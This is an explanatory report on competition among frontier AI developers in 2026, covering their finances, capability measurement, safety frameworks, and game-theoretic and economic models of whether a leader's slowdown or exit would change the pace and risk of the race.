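# Competition among frontier AI developers, and whether replacing the leader would change the race

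## Who is racing, and what would it mean to replace the leader?

A frontier developer is a company whose best artificial intelligence model is at or near the level of the most capable any company has built. In late 2026 the main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and several Chinese companies compete with them. They sell much the same things: chatbots for the public, coding assistants, and metered access to their models for other businesses. The leader is the developer with the most capable model at a given date.

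People often say that incentives drive the AI race, so if the leading company slowed down or disappeared, the next one would take its place and little would change. If that is right, one company's caution achieves very little. This view combines at least three separate claims, and people apply it to at least four different events. Telling these apart requires some background on who the companies are and how they bring a model to market.

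### The developers

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, depends on outside investors. In March 2026 it closed a $122 billion funding round, anchored by Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, at a valuation of $852 billion. Press reports from November describe a further $11 billion raised at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, though *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (The Rio Times, 2026) cites no written confirmation from the company. OpenAI needs the money because its adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, on revenue of about $10 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. About 100 million people, or 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, pay for it. Businesses also pay for access to OpenAI's models and for Codex, its coding agent.

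Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relied on private investors until 19 November 2026, when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq. The offering raised $81.3 billion, and business partners including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia put in another $26 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and more than 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 over twelve months, so large business accounts are very important to it. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.

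Google DeepMind does not need outside investors because Google owns it and can fund it from advertising. According to Business Standard's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model*, DeepMind's Gemini models underlie the AI answers in Search, Google's main source of profit, as well as Maps, Gmail and Chrome, each of which has more than a billion users. Meta can likewise fund its Muse models from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. It sells some of them very cheaply. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* lists Muse Ember at $0.10 per million input tokens (a token is a chunk of text, usually a little shorter than a word). Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, raised $20 billion, including $3 billion from the Saudi company Humain, and then merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion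 in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). SpaceX raised $75 billion on the stock market in June.

Among the Chinese developers, Alibaba can fund its Qwen models from e-commerce and cloud computing. DeepSeek, a younger company, was close to a $12 billion funding round in October, according to Nairametrics. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, Z.ai makes GLM, and the large technology companies Tencent and Xiaomi have their own models. Several of these developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough hardware can run the models. They also tend to charge less. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on model rankings from IT之家, lists DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at $0.15 per million input tokens and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at $8.

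These companies compete, but they also have financial ties to one another. Microsoft and Amazon are large investors in both OpenAI and Anthropic (Siegler, 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*). Google competes with Anthropic for customers while holding a stake in it worth more than $100 billion at the IPO offer price. Anthropic also has large computing contracts with Alphabet and SpaceX, the parents of two of its competitors (Mint, *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*). If Anthropic did badly, Google would gain customers but lose a lot of money on its stake.

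### From training run to release

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they feed a very large neural network huge amounts of text and other data, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the network's weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks repeatedly, and an algorithm strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. A training run can cost as much as $400 million, according to an analyst's estimate quoted in Business Standard. Spending on training does not always lead to a product. Google promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June 2026, missed the date and then abandoned the model.

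Next, staff and sometimes outside evaluators test the model. They run it on benchmarks (standard sets of problems with a scoring rule), probe it for dangerous abilities and try to make it misbehave. The company then adds safeguards, such as filters that block requests for help with a cyberattack, and decides who can use the model. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic restricts it mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026).

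All of this takes time, and in the meantime the company's own employees can use the model. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, wrote that the company's GPT-6 Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release, and that it had let his team bring some plans forward by six months (quoted in Liberty 2026, *Living One Model Ahead*). Sottiaux was also advertising a product, so the six-month figure should be treated with some caution, but it is plausible that early access sped up his team's work. A company may also hold a model back over safety concerns. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources and reported, according to Business Today's *Stop training new models*, that the unreleased models at both companies are far more capable than the public ones. For either reason,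 a developer's best internal model may be months ahead of anything a customer can buy.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Judging who leads, and by how much, requires a way to measure models. Single benchmarks aren't useful for long, because the best models reach the top of the scale within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score per model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The version it describes uses 41 benchmarks.

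The stitching works roughly as follows. Each model has an unknown capability C, and each benchmark has an unknown difficulty D and steepness a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

and a statistical fit finds the values of C, D and a that best match all the results at once. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Take an invented benchmark with a = 0.2. A model 5 points above its difficulty should score 73%, and a model 20 points above it 98%. Another 5 points of capability would then add only about one percentage point, so this benchmark could no longer tell two strong models apart, and the fit has to lean on harder ones.

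The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. In theory, a ten-point difference represents the same gap in capability anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, a five-point gain was associated with roughly a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete, as measured by the evaluation nonprofit METR.

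The index has several weaknesses, most of which Epoch acknowledges. Developers can tune a model to do well on benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, and if so, the index understates how far those models trail. A specialised model may score low overall but excel at its speciality. New data also change old scores. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) put Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, and *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put it at 166 in October. That two-point change is as large as Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 in Lee's comparison, so a lead of that size is weak evidence that one model is better.

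An overall score also can't show differences between fields. Lee found Astra ahead overall and in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 ahead in software engineering. High scores do not guarantee useful work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's office. None of the models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

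For the question of replacement, the most awkward limit is that a model its developer keeps to itself will usually have no ECI score, because a score requires at least four benchmark results. In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, Brinton tried to estimate Anthropic's internal lead from a METR chart and got an average of about five points between late February and late September 2026. The chart's scale is labelled AECI, which is probably Anthropic's in-house version of the index. According to a page of third-party notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic added many private benchmarks to that version, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. The estimate is also one person's reading of one chart, and no comparable public series exists for Anthropic's rivals.

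### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which tests and safeguards a model needs before the developer continues training it or releases it. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. A typical framework lists a few dangerous capabilities, such as giving serious help with a biological weapon or carrying out cyberattacks without human direction. It sets a threshold for each and describes the protections a model needs if it crosses that threshold.

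The protections can apply before training as well as before release, since a thief can steal an unreleased model. Beyond what the law requires, though, the developer writes the framework, runs most of the tests, judges the results and can revise the text. A rival with a laxer framework does not have to adopt a stricter one.

### Three kinds of replacement

Suppose a company named Alder leads the field. It releases a new model every three months, after two weeks of testing. In January a court shuts Alder down. By March its competitor Birch has a model as good as the one Alder had planned for the spring, and by the summer most of Alder's customers have signed with Birch. But Birch has always tested its models for three months and released one a year, and it keeps to that schedule after taking the lead.

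Birch has replaced Alder in capability: it reached the level Alder would have reached, at about the same date. It has also replaced Alder in the market, because it took over the customers, contracts and revenue. It has not replaced Alder in conduct, which would require it to take the same risks and set the same pace. Anyone who looked only at benchmark scores and sales would conclude that Alder's closure had changed nothing, and would have missed the part that matters most for safety. (The difference could just as well run the other way, with Birch the more reckless of the two.)

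According to the structural argument, the race follows from incentives all developers face, not from the character of any one of them. If so, Birch would not keep its slow habits once it was in front. A change in which developer leads in capability or market share does not necessarily show whether the argument is true.

### Four events that are easy to confuse

A leader slows down when it trains fewer or smaller models, or trains them later. The models it uses internally, as well as those it releases, then improve more slowly than they would have.

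Withholding a release is a much weaker step. Customers go without the model, but employees can still use it, including to build the next one. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) discusses a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a legal waiting period before a developer may use a new model to help create a more capable one. Such a rule would be pointless if keeping a model from the public already prevented that use. Withholding does stop rivals from training their own models on the new model's answers, a practice known as distillation. Mint reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its terms of service brought in 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue, and says these customers likely included other developers distilling its models.

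If the leader leaves the industry, its people, computing power and customers become available to its rivals. Anthropic, for example, has $900.9 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, and if it closed, its suppliers would presumably look for other buyers. An exit could therefore speed up the rivals, whereas a leader that only slowed down would keep its staff and chips.

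A change of chief executive leaves all of those assets in place, and it may not even change who makes the decisions. Anthropic's seven co-founders together hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and any four of them can settle an ordinary issue. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal. If Amodei stepped down as chief executive, those arrangements would remain. His departure would mostly test whether the company behaves differently, since it would initially have the same models and customers.

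### The claim under test

The claim is that if the leading developer slowed down, withheld its models, left the industry or changed its chief executive, a developer just as capable and commercially successful would soon be in the lead, taking much the same risks at much the same pace.

The claim under test is often confused with a weaker idea. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin sees a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if someone can invent the technology, someone sooner or later will. That belief may be right, but it could still hold if the technology came ten years later or from a far more careful inventor, and the claim under test rules out both.

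To judge whether rivals could replace the leader in capability, it helps to know when each company reached a given level. The claim that they could would be supported if several rivals regularly reached the leader's level within a few months and kept up their speed when the leader stopped. Long gaps would count against it. A slowdown among rivals once they had nobody to follow would also count against it, because it would suggest they had been gaining from the leader by copying its outputs and methods and by buying inputs once they were cheap. Public scores can overstate or understate the gap, since two companies that look level may have very different models in-house.

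Contracts and revenue show whether rivals have replaced the leader in the market. They have if customers who lose access to the leader's model move to a rival within weeks and stay there, but not if those customers wait for the leader to come back or make do with an older model, or if the rivals lack the computing power to serve them.

Conduct is the hardest to observe. If the claim is right, companies with different founders, owners and charters will behave alike under the same pressure. They will have similar testing times and safety spending, and will loosen their frameworks soon after a competitor does. Lasting differences between companies in the same competitive position would be evidence against the claim, as would a developer that held back to its own serious disadvantage and did not reverse course when a rival overtook it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on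 AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day Anthropic listed, Amodei said it would pace both training and deployment and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". Such promises are weak evidence either way, because a chief executive who would later give way could make the same ones as a sincere one. Better evidence would come from how a company acts when it has fallen behind and has a model ready that, according to its own tests, it should not release.

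## Why might incentives, rather than particular companies, drive the race?

Government officials, AI researchers and critics of the industry all make versions of the argument that incentives drive the race. On 8 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The same day Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human ability and can build its own successors. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported both statements and found that executives and researchers increasingly believed they could not safely slow down on their own, and wanted governments or rivals to restrain the whole field.

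These people do not all think the leader is replaceable in the same sense. Coxon judged both companies irresponsible. Bessent was talking about countries, and according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, he also told a congressional committee that it matters whether "the good guys or the bad guys" have the technology. So he expects China to take the lead if the United States slows down, but not to behave as well with the technology. He also had a political reason to stress the danger, as The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* suggests that he had in mind Americans who object to data centres near their homes. Victor Gao of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Chinese think tank, makes a similar argument from China's side. According to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*,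 he said China was pushing ahead because it would never allow any country to dominate AI.

### Four premises

The argument that a new leader would behave like the old one rests on four premises: being ahead brings a large reward; investors, staff and customers can move to a rival; a catastrophe would hurt everyone, so each firm counts only part of the damage; and no authority can bind all the firms.

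*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists influence over technical standards, access to new markets and military advantage as possible rewards. The argument depends on how much more the first firm gains than the second. Enormously valuable AI could still give nobody a reason to hurry if the second firm to build it did nearly as well as the first.

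When customers and researchers can easily switch firms, a firm that slows down and falls behind loses both, and many of them go to its competitors and strengthen them. But if customers can leave one leader so easily, they can also leave the next, so being ahead is worth less. Easy switching and a large reward for leading are compatible only if a lead brings rewards quickly, or if firms expect somebody eventually to get so far ahead that nobody can catch up.

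*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes losing control of a superintelligent system as a public cost, because it threatens the developer and its rivals alike. A firm that races keeps the profits if things go well, but most of the people harmed if things go badly had no stake in the firm. It will therefore accept more risk than it would if it bore all the harm itself.

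The lack of a common authority is clearest between countries. In November 2026 Bessent said that the United States and China would set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing models, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the arrangement includes no commitment to slow development. Within one country, the lack of a common authority is a weaker explanation, since a government could limit every developer on its territory. But President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, so fear of losing the race is one reason nobody restrains it.

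These premises support the three kinds of replacement to very different degrees. Market replacement follows almost directly from customers' ability to switch, as long as a rival has a good enough model and enough computing power to serve them.

A large reward gives Birch a reason to reach Alder's level, and Alder's former staff and investors would help, but Birch must also have the know-how and the chips, which none of the four premises supplies. Birch must also want the same thing as Alder. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) argues that the two countries have different goals, with China ahead in physical AI and the United States in large models and the tools built around them. Alvin Wang Graylin, a guest on the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, flatly rejects the idea that China would race on to victory if America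 slowed down.

Replacement in conduct depends on all four premises. Even if they all hold, they show only the direction of the pressure, not that it is equally strong for every firm. Google, which has advertising income, and OpenAI, which depends on outside investors, might respond quite differently to the same rival.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

People who make the structural argument often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. If that description is accurate, it hardly matters who the players are, because anyone in their position would race.

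*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, uses a simple model to test whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In the model, two companies, again the invented Alder and Birch, must each either race to build superintelligence or pause. A company gains W if it wins and loses W if the other company wins. Whoever builds the system loses control of it with probability q, in which case each company loses D. If both pause, both get 0.

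A company that races alone is sure to get there first. It gains W with probability 1 − q and loses D with probability q, so its expected payoff is

(1 − q)W − qD.

If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so the possible gain and loss of W cancel out, leaving an expected payoff of −qD. The table gives Alder's expected payoffs when W is 10 and D is 90, first with a 5% risk of catastrophe and then with a 20% risk.

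| Choices | Alder's expected payoff | Risk 5% | Risk 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Alder races | (1 − q)W − qD | 5 | −10 |
| Only Birch races | −(1 − q)W − qD | −14 | −26 |
| Both race | −qD | −4.5 | −18 |

At 5%, Alder does better by racing whether Birch pauses (5 rather than 0) or races (−4.5 rather than −14). Birch has the same payoffs, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both race and each ends up with −4.5, though each would have had 0 if both had paused.

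At 20%, Alder should still race if Birch does, since −18 is better than −26. But if Birch pauses, racing alone now has an expected payoff of −10, and Alder does better to pause too. Both pausing and both racing are stable, because neither company gains by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Each will hunt the stag if he trusts the other to do the same.

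The game changes from one to the other where racing alone has an expected payoff of exactly zero. Setting (1 − q)W − qD = 0 gives

q = W / (W + D),

or 10% in this example. If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold falls to 1%. The post is partly a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who had claimed that mutual restraint could not work unless the chance of doom was well above 50%. He would be right only if catastrophe were no worse than victory is good.

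Abraham and colleagues reach a similar result in a different way. In their model, two countries choose between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one, and exactly one of them develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Suppose coming first is worth 100 more than coming second, and a country that keeps the normal pace has a 30% chance of beating one that speeds up. Speeding up alone then raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%, for an expected gain of 20. If the shared loss from going fast is less than 20, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is more, they can coordinate on the normal pace.

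How bad losing would be does not affect the threshold, because the threshold compares racing alone with a mutual pause, and neither involves losing. So the post is right that fear of a rival's victory cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But that fear still makes a pause harder to reach, which the post does not explore. With a 20% risk and the payoffs in the table, Alder should pause if it is at least 44% confident that Birch will. If losing to Birch were as bad as the catastrophe, a loss of 90, Alder would need to be 80% confident. Bessent said that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters". Someone who believes that could accept that the race is a stag hunt and still want to be nearly certain that the rival will pause before pausing themselves.

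In a stag hunt, the obstacle is each side's doubt that the other will cooperate. An agreement would not strictly need penalties, because neither side would gain by breaking it. But each would need a reliable way to check that the other was keeping it, which a channel for reporting incidents does not provide.

### What the simple game leaves out

Pausing also hurts the companies, because investors have funded them on the expectation of growth. If a pause lowers each company's payoff by 5 in the example above, the threshold rises from 10% to 15%. The loss D also has to be measured as the company sees it. If the full damage is 90 and the company counts only a tenth of it, the threshold is about 53%, which is close to Ash's figure. Counting only part of the shared danger can therefore turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. A commenter on the post adds that building superintelligence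 quickly might let an individual decision-maker live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. That would increase the value of winning and raise the threshold again.

The game is also played only once, whereas real developers sell a series of models on the way to AGI. Abraham and colleagues let their game run for many rounds, with some return in each until AGI arrives. Suppose there is a 10% chance of AGI in every round, and a country that speeds up alone earns one unit more per round than it would if both kept to the normal pace. The shared cost must then exceed 29, rather than 20, for the normal pace to be stable. For companies, that extra unit would be the customers they win from a slower competitor, so restraint is considerably harder when customers can switch easily. But repeated play also lets each side threaten to speed up permanently if the other cheats, which can sustain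 cooperation as long as cheating is visible.

Alder and Birch are equally matched in the simple game, but a leader and a follower may have different incentives. Roussel and colleagues model two states with a capability gap between them. They assume racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, while a state that pauses gives up speed for maximum safety and can still win. Suppose the winner takes everything, there is little uncertainty about the technology, and the leader would win nine times out of ten if both made the same choice. Their formulas then imply that the leader should pause, even if the follower races, once a catastrophe is about as bad as winning is good. The follower should race, even if the leader pauses, until a catastrophe is about 3.7 times as bad as winning is good. With no gap, both should race until it is about 1.6 times as bad. A firm that inherits the lead with a rival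 close behind would therefore be under more pressure to race than a firm with a long lead, even if the two were otherwise identical.

These models have two players, mostly countries, and adding more firms can change the results. Abraham and colleagues list other possibilities the models omit, including that coming second is an advantage, that accidents provoke a public backlash that stalls the fastest firms, and that the players disagree about the risks.

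### Do developers really gain by racing?

Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that the fact that AI developers are moving fast does not show that doing so is in their interest. She imagines chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Their effort does not make chess the right way to win. She also compares developers to cities that each hurry to drag a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies get one. None of the cities knows whether the horse contains treasure or soldiers, and the fact that others are pulling is a poor reason to join in.

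In the two-player game, the risk of catastrophe is the same whether one company races or both do, so once Birch is racing, Alder adds no danger by joining. But in Grace's story each additional horse adds danger, above all to the city that brings it in. Suppose that each racing company's system has a separate 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, whoever finishes first. If both race, the total risk is 36%, and Alder's expected payoff is −32.4. If Alder pauses while Birch races, its expected payoff is −26, so Alder should pause whatever Birch does. With these payoffs that holds for any risk above about 11%, so the game is a stag hunt only in a narrow range of risks. The post's author acknowledges in the comments that the game changes this way if a loser's system can also cause catastrophe. Much of the structural argument therefore depends on whether "they would build it anyway" means that one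 more builder adds no risk.

One reply to Grace is that firms act on the incentives they believe they have. If every chief executive thinks that coming second means ruin, they will all race, even if they are all mistaken. Roussel and colleagues make the same assumption about states, writing that their decisions depend on how much harm they think losing control would do, not how much it would actually do. The reply is plausible, but it weakens the structural argument, because leaders' beliefs about risk differ and can change. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, thinks that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment (AI whose goals do not quite match people's). Two people with such different views could face the same payoffs and choose differently,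 and then it would matter which of them was in charge.

Two companies that do not trust each other will race in a stag hunt as well as in a prisoner's dilemma, so the firms' present behaviour cannot show which game they are in. A better test would be how one company responds when its rival verifiably pauses. It would pause too in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would take advantage of the rival's pause.

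Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, question the size of the reward. The two law professors argue that AI competition between the United States and China, unlike the race to the Moon, has no finish line, and that competitors will soon catch up with whoever is ahead. Their main reason is that knowledge spreads. OpenAI disclosed little about the methods behind o1, its first reasoning model, when it released the model in September 2024, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. Four months later, DeepSeek had its own reasoning model. Arbel and Tokson contrast this with stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, where leads have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and manufacturing experience. They also note that users increasingly treat models as interchangeable and choose them based on cost and convenience.

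If they are right, being ahead is worth less than politicians claim, but rivals can also replace a leader in capability more easily, at least while there is a leader to learn from. Their case against racing is stronger for countries than for companies. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, observes that nobody won the race for the car in a way that changed the balance of power, although Karl Benz and Henry Ford both got rich. Time's *AI is not arms race* (2023) points out that whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people, but matters a great deal to the investors and researchers involved. A lead of a few months could be well worth having for a company with revenue on Anthropic's scale, even if it made little difference to the country.

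The race might have a finish line if AI systems became able to improve themselves so quickly that a small lead became overwhelming. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, because returns usually diminish and hardware and electricity would still limit growth. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* adds that a sudden takeoff would also give developers the least time to correct a system's faults before a far more powerful version replaced it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the same point about states in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, which is also when the theoretical risk of losing control is highest. In the two-player game W and q are separate numbers, but if these writers are right, a very large W tends to come with a high q. Someone could still defend racing by arguing that even a very fast takeoff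 would be easy to control, but they could not assume both the prize of a sudden takeoff and the much lower risk of gradual progress.

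## What do economic models predict if one developer slows down or leaves?

The two-player game gives each company one rival and two choices, racing or pausing, so it can't show how much a rival would slow down if the leader did, or what happens when one of three companies leaves. Several researchers, most of them economists, have built models that can. Most of these models predict that one company's decision makes some difference, but the predictions differ in the size of the effect and occasionally in its direction.

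### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

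Suppose every team knows what the others can do, enmity is 1, Alder's capability is 1.5 and Birch's is 1.4. If Alder set its precautions at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, its score would be 1.0, and Birch could overtake it with precautions of just under 0.4. To be sure of winning, Alder has to cut its precautions to 0.1, and it then causes a disaster with probability 90%. In general, the winner's level of precautions is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up and e is enmity, so a larger lead allows the winner to take more precautions until it reaches that maximum.

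To see what happens on average, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum μ. With μ at 2, dropping all precautions gains a team as much as half the full range of capability. If enmity is 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
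| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams or more information make the race more dangerous. When no team knows even its own capability, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1, where n is the number of teams. Each team in a larger field is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by being careless. When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take fewer precautions.

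Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions to both patterns. When teams know only their own capability, a larger field can be safer, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team seldom beats many others. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 4, the chance of disaster is 4.0% with five teams and 4.7% with two. When enmity and μ are both low, teams that know each other's capabilities can also be safer than teams that don't.

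The drop from 53% to 42% in the last column compares three teams drawn at random with two, so it doesn't show the effect of the leader leaving. If the best of three teams leaves, the new winner's safety depends on the gap between the old second and third teams. On average, that gap is exactly as wide as the one between the old first and second, so the probability of disaster stays at 53%. If the runner-up leaves instead, the leader has much more room to be careful, and the probability falls to 19%. The paper doesn't work through these cases, but these results follow from its assumptions.

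The structural argument is therefore exactly right, on average, about a leader's exit from this race. But this result depends on capabilities being spread evenly, which may not be true of the real industry. If Alder and Birch were almost level and a third company, Cedar, were far behind, Alder's exit would leave Birch with a long lead and plenty of room for caution. If Alder were far ahead of two evenly matched rivals, its exit would be dangerous.

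### Luck, and what rivals know about each other

The highest score always wins in that model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the set-up, with two states instead of many teams, but let the weaker state get lucky. State 1 wins with probability

exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)),

where k is a state's capability minus its safety and m measures how decisive a lead is. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. At m = 6 a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning, and at m = 50 it gives more than 99%.

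A more decisive race is usually more dangerous because cutting corners improves a developer's odds of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether the race is safer when rivals know each other's capabilities. States compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut their precautions sharply if they learn they are close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with enmity at 0.9, the second effect is stronger when decisiveness (m) is above 6, so openness makes the race more dangerous than secrecy. Below 6, openness makes it safer. Armstrong and colleagues had already found that openness could help when enmity was low. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that it can also help between bitter rivals if the outcome depends enough on luck.

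The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly to catch up. By 1961 it had 40, and discovered that the Soviet Union had 4. A developer that stops sharing information about its models could frighten its rivals in a similar way, even if it had slowed down.

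Races are more dangerous in models where the loser's system can also cause a disaster than in models where only the winner's can, because each developer leaves part of the work of preventing a disaster to the other. This supports Grace's objection that each extra developer adds danger.

### The price of a month's delay

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, builds a numerical model of a race between companies during a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers, with 5% going to safety. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, each company keeps a business worth B, and one of them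 also wins a prize Π. A company is more likely to win the prize if it finishes early.

Finishing later gives safety researchers more time to learn how to control each new model. The benefit shows up in the cumulative hazard H, which is related to the probability of catastrophe by 1 − e^(−H) (here e is the mathematical constant), so a hazard of 1.39 means a 75% chance. Gan calls the fall in H from one more month of delay the value of a month. In his main case this value is high when companies race and shrinks as they slow down. Each company slows until the value has fallen to a certain level, its hurdle:

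hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)Π/(Π + NB),

where N is the number of companies.

Suppose Alder, one of three companies, considers finishing a month later. At a discount rate r of 0.25% a month, the delay reduces Alder's expected value by 0.25%. Alder also becomes less likely to win the prize, which reduces it by another 2.5%. In return, everyone is less likely to suffer a catastrophe. But Alder's system accounts for only a third of the industry's hazard, so its delay reduces the risk only a third as much as the same delay by all three would. To offset Alder's 2.75% loss, the safety benefit of a month's delay by all three would have to be three times as large, or about 8.3%.

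The first term, Nr, is the cost of waiting, r, multiplied by N because each company counts only one Nth of the hazard it could remove. The second term represents the contest for the prize. In it, κ (kappa) measures how much a head start helps. At Gan's value of 0.075, each month ahead multiplies a company's odds against a given rival by about 1.08, and a year ahead multiplies them by 2.5. The factor N − 1 is the number of rivals from whom a company can take the prize. The last factor, Π/(Π + NB), is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. With three companies and Π = 3B, this share is one half, because the prize is worth as much as their three businesses together.

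An additional company shrinks each company's share of the prize but adds another rival to beat. The second effect is larger, so the hurdle rises with the number of companies, N, and they race harder. Gan also works out a common rule that binds every company to the single research share that is best for them jointly. The hurdle under this rule is only r, because the whole hazard counts and some company wins the prize in any case.

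| | Waiting, Nr | Contest | Hurdle per month | Compute for research | Takeoff | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies | 0.50% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three companies | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four companies | 1.00% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | none | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In the model, four companies already put everything except their safety share into research, so adding a fifth makes no further difference. The common rule goes to the other extreme, nearly stopping capability research and relying on growth in computing power for the remaining progress. This is partly because the companies' objective leaves out revenue from customers during the takeoff, so they lose nothing in the model by going years without a much better product. A common rule that could delay the end of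 the takeoff by at most a year would reduce the probability of catastrophe to 47%.

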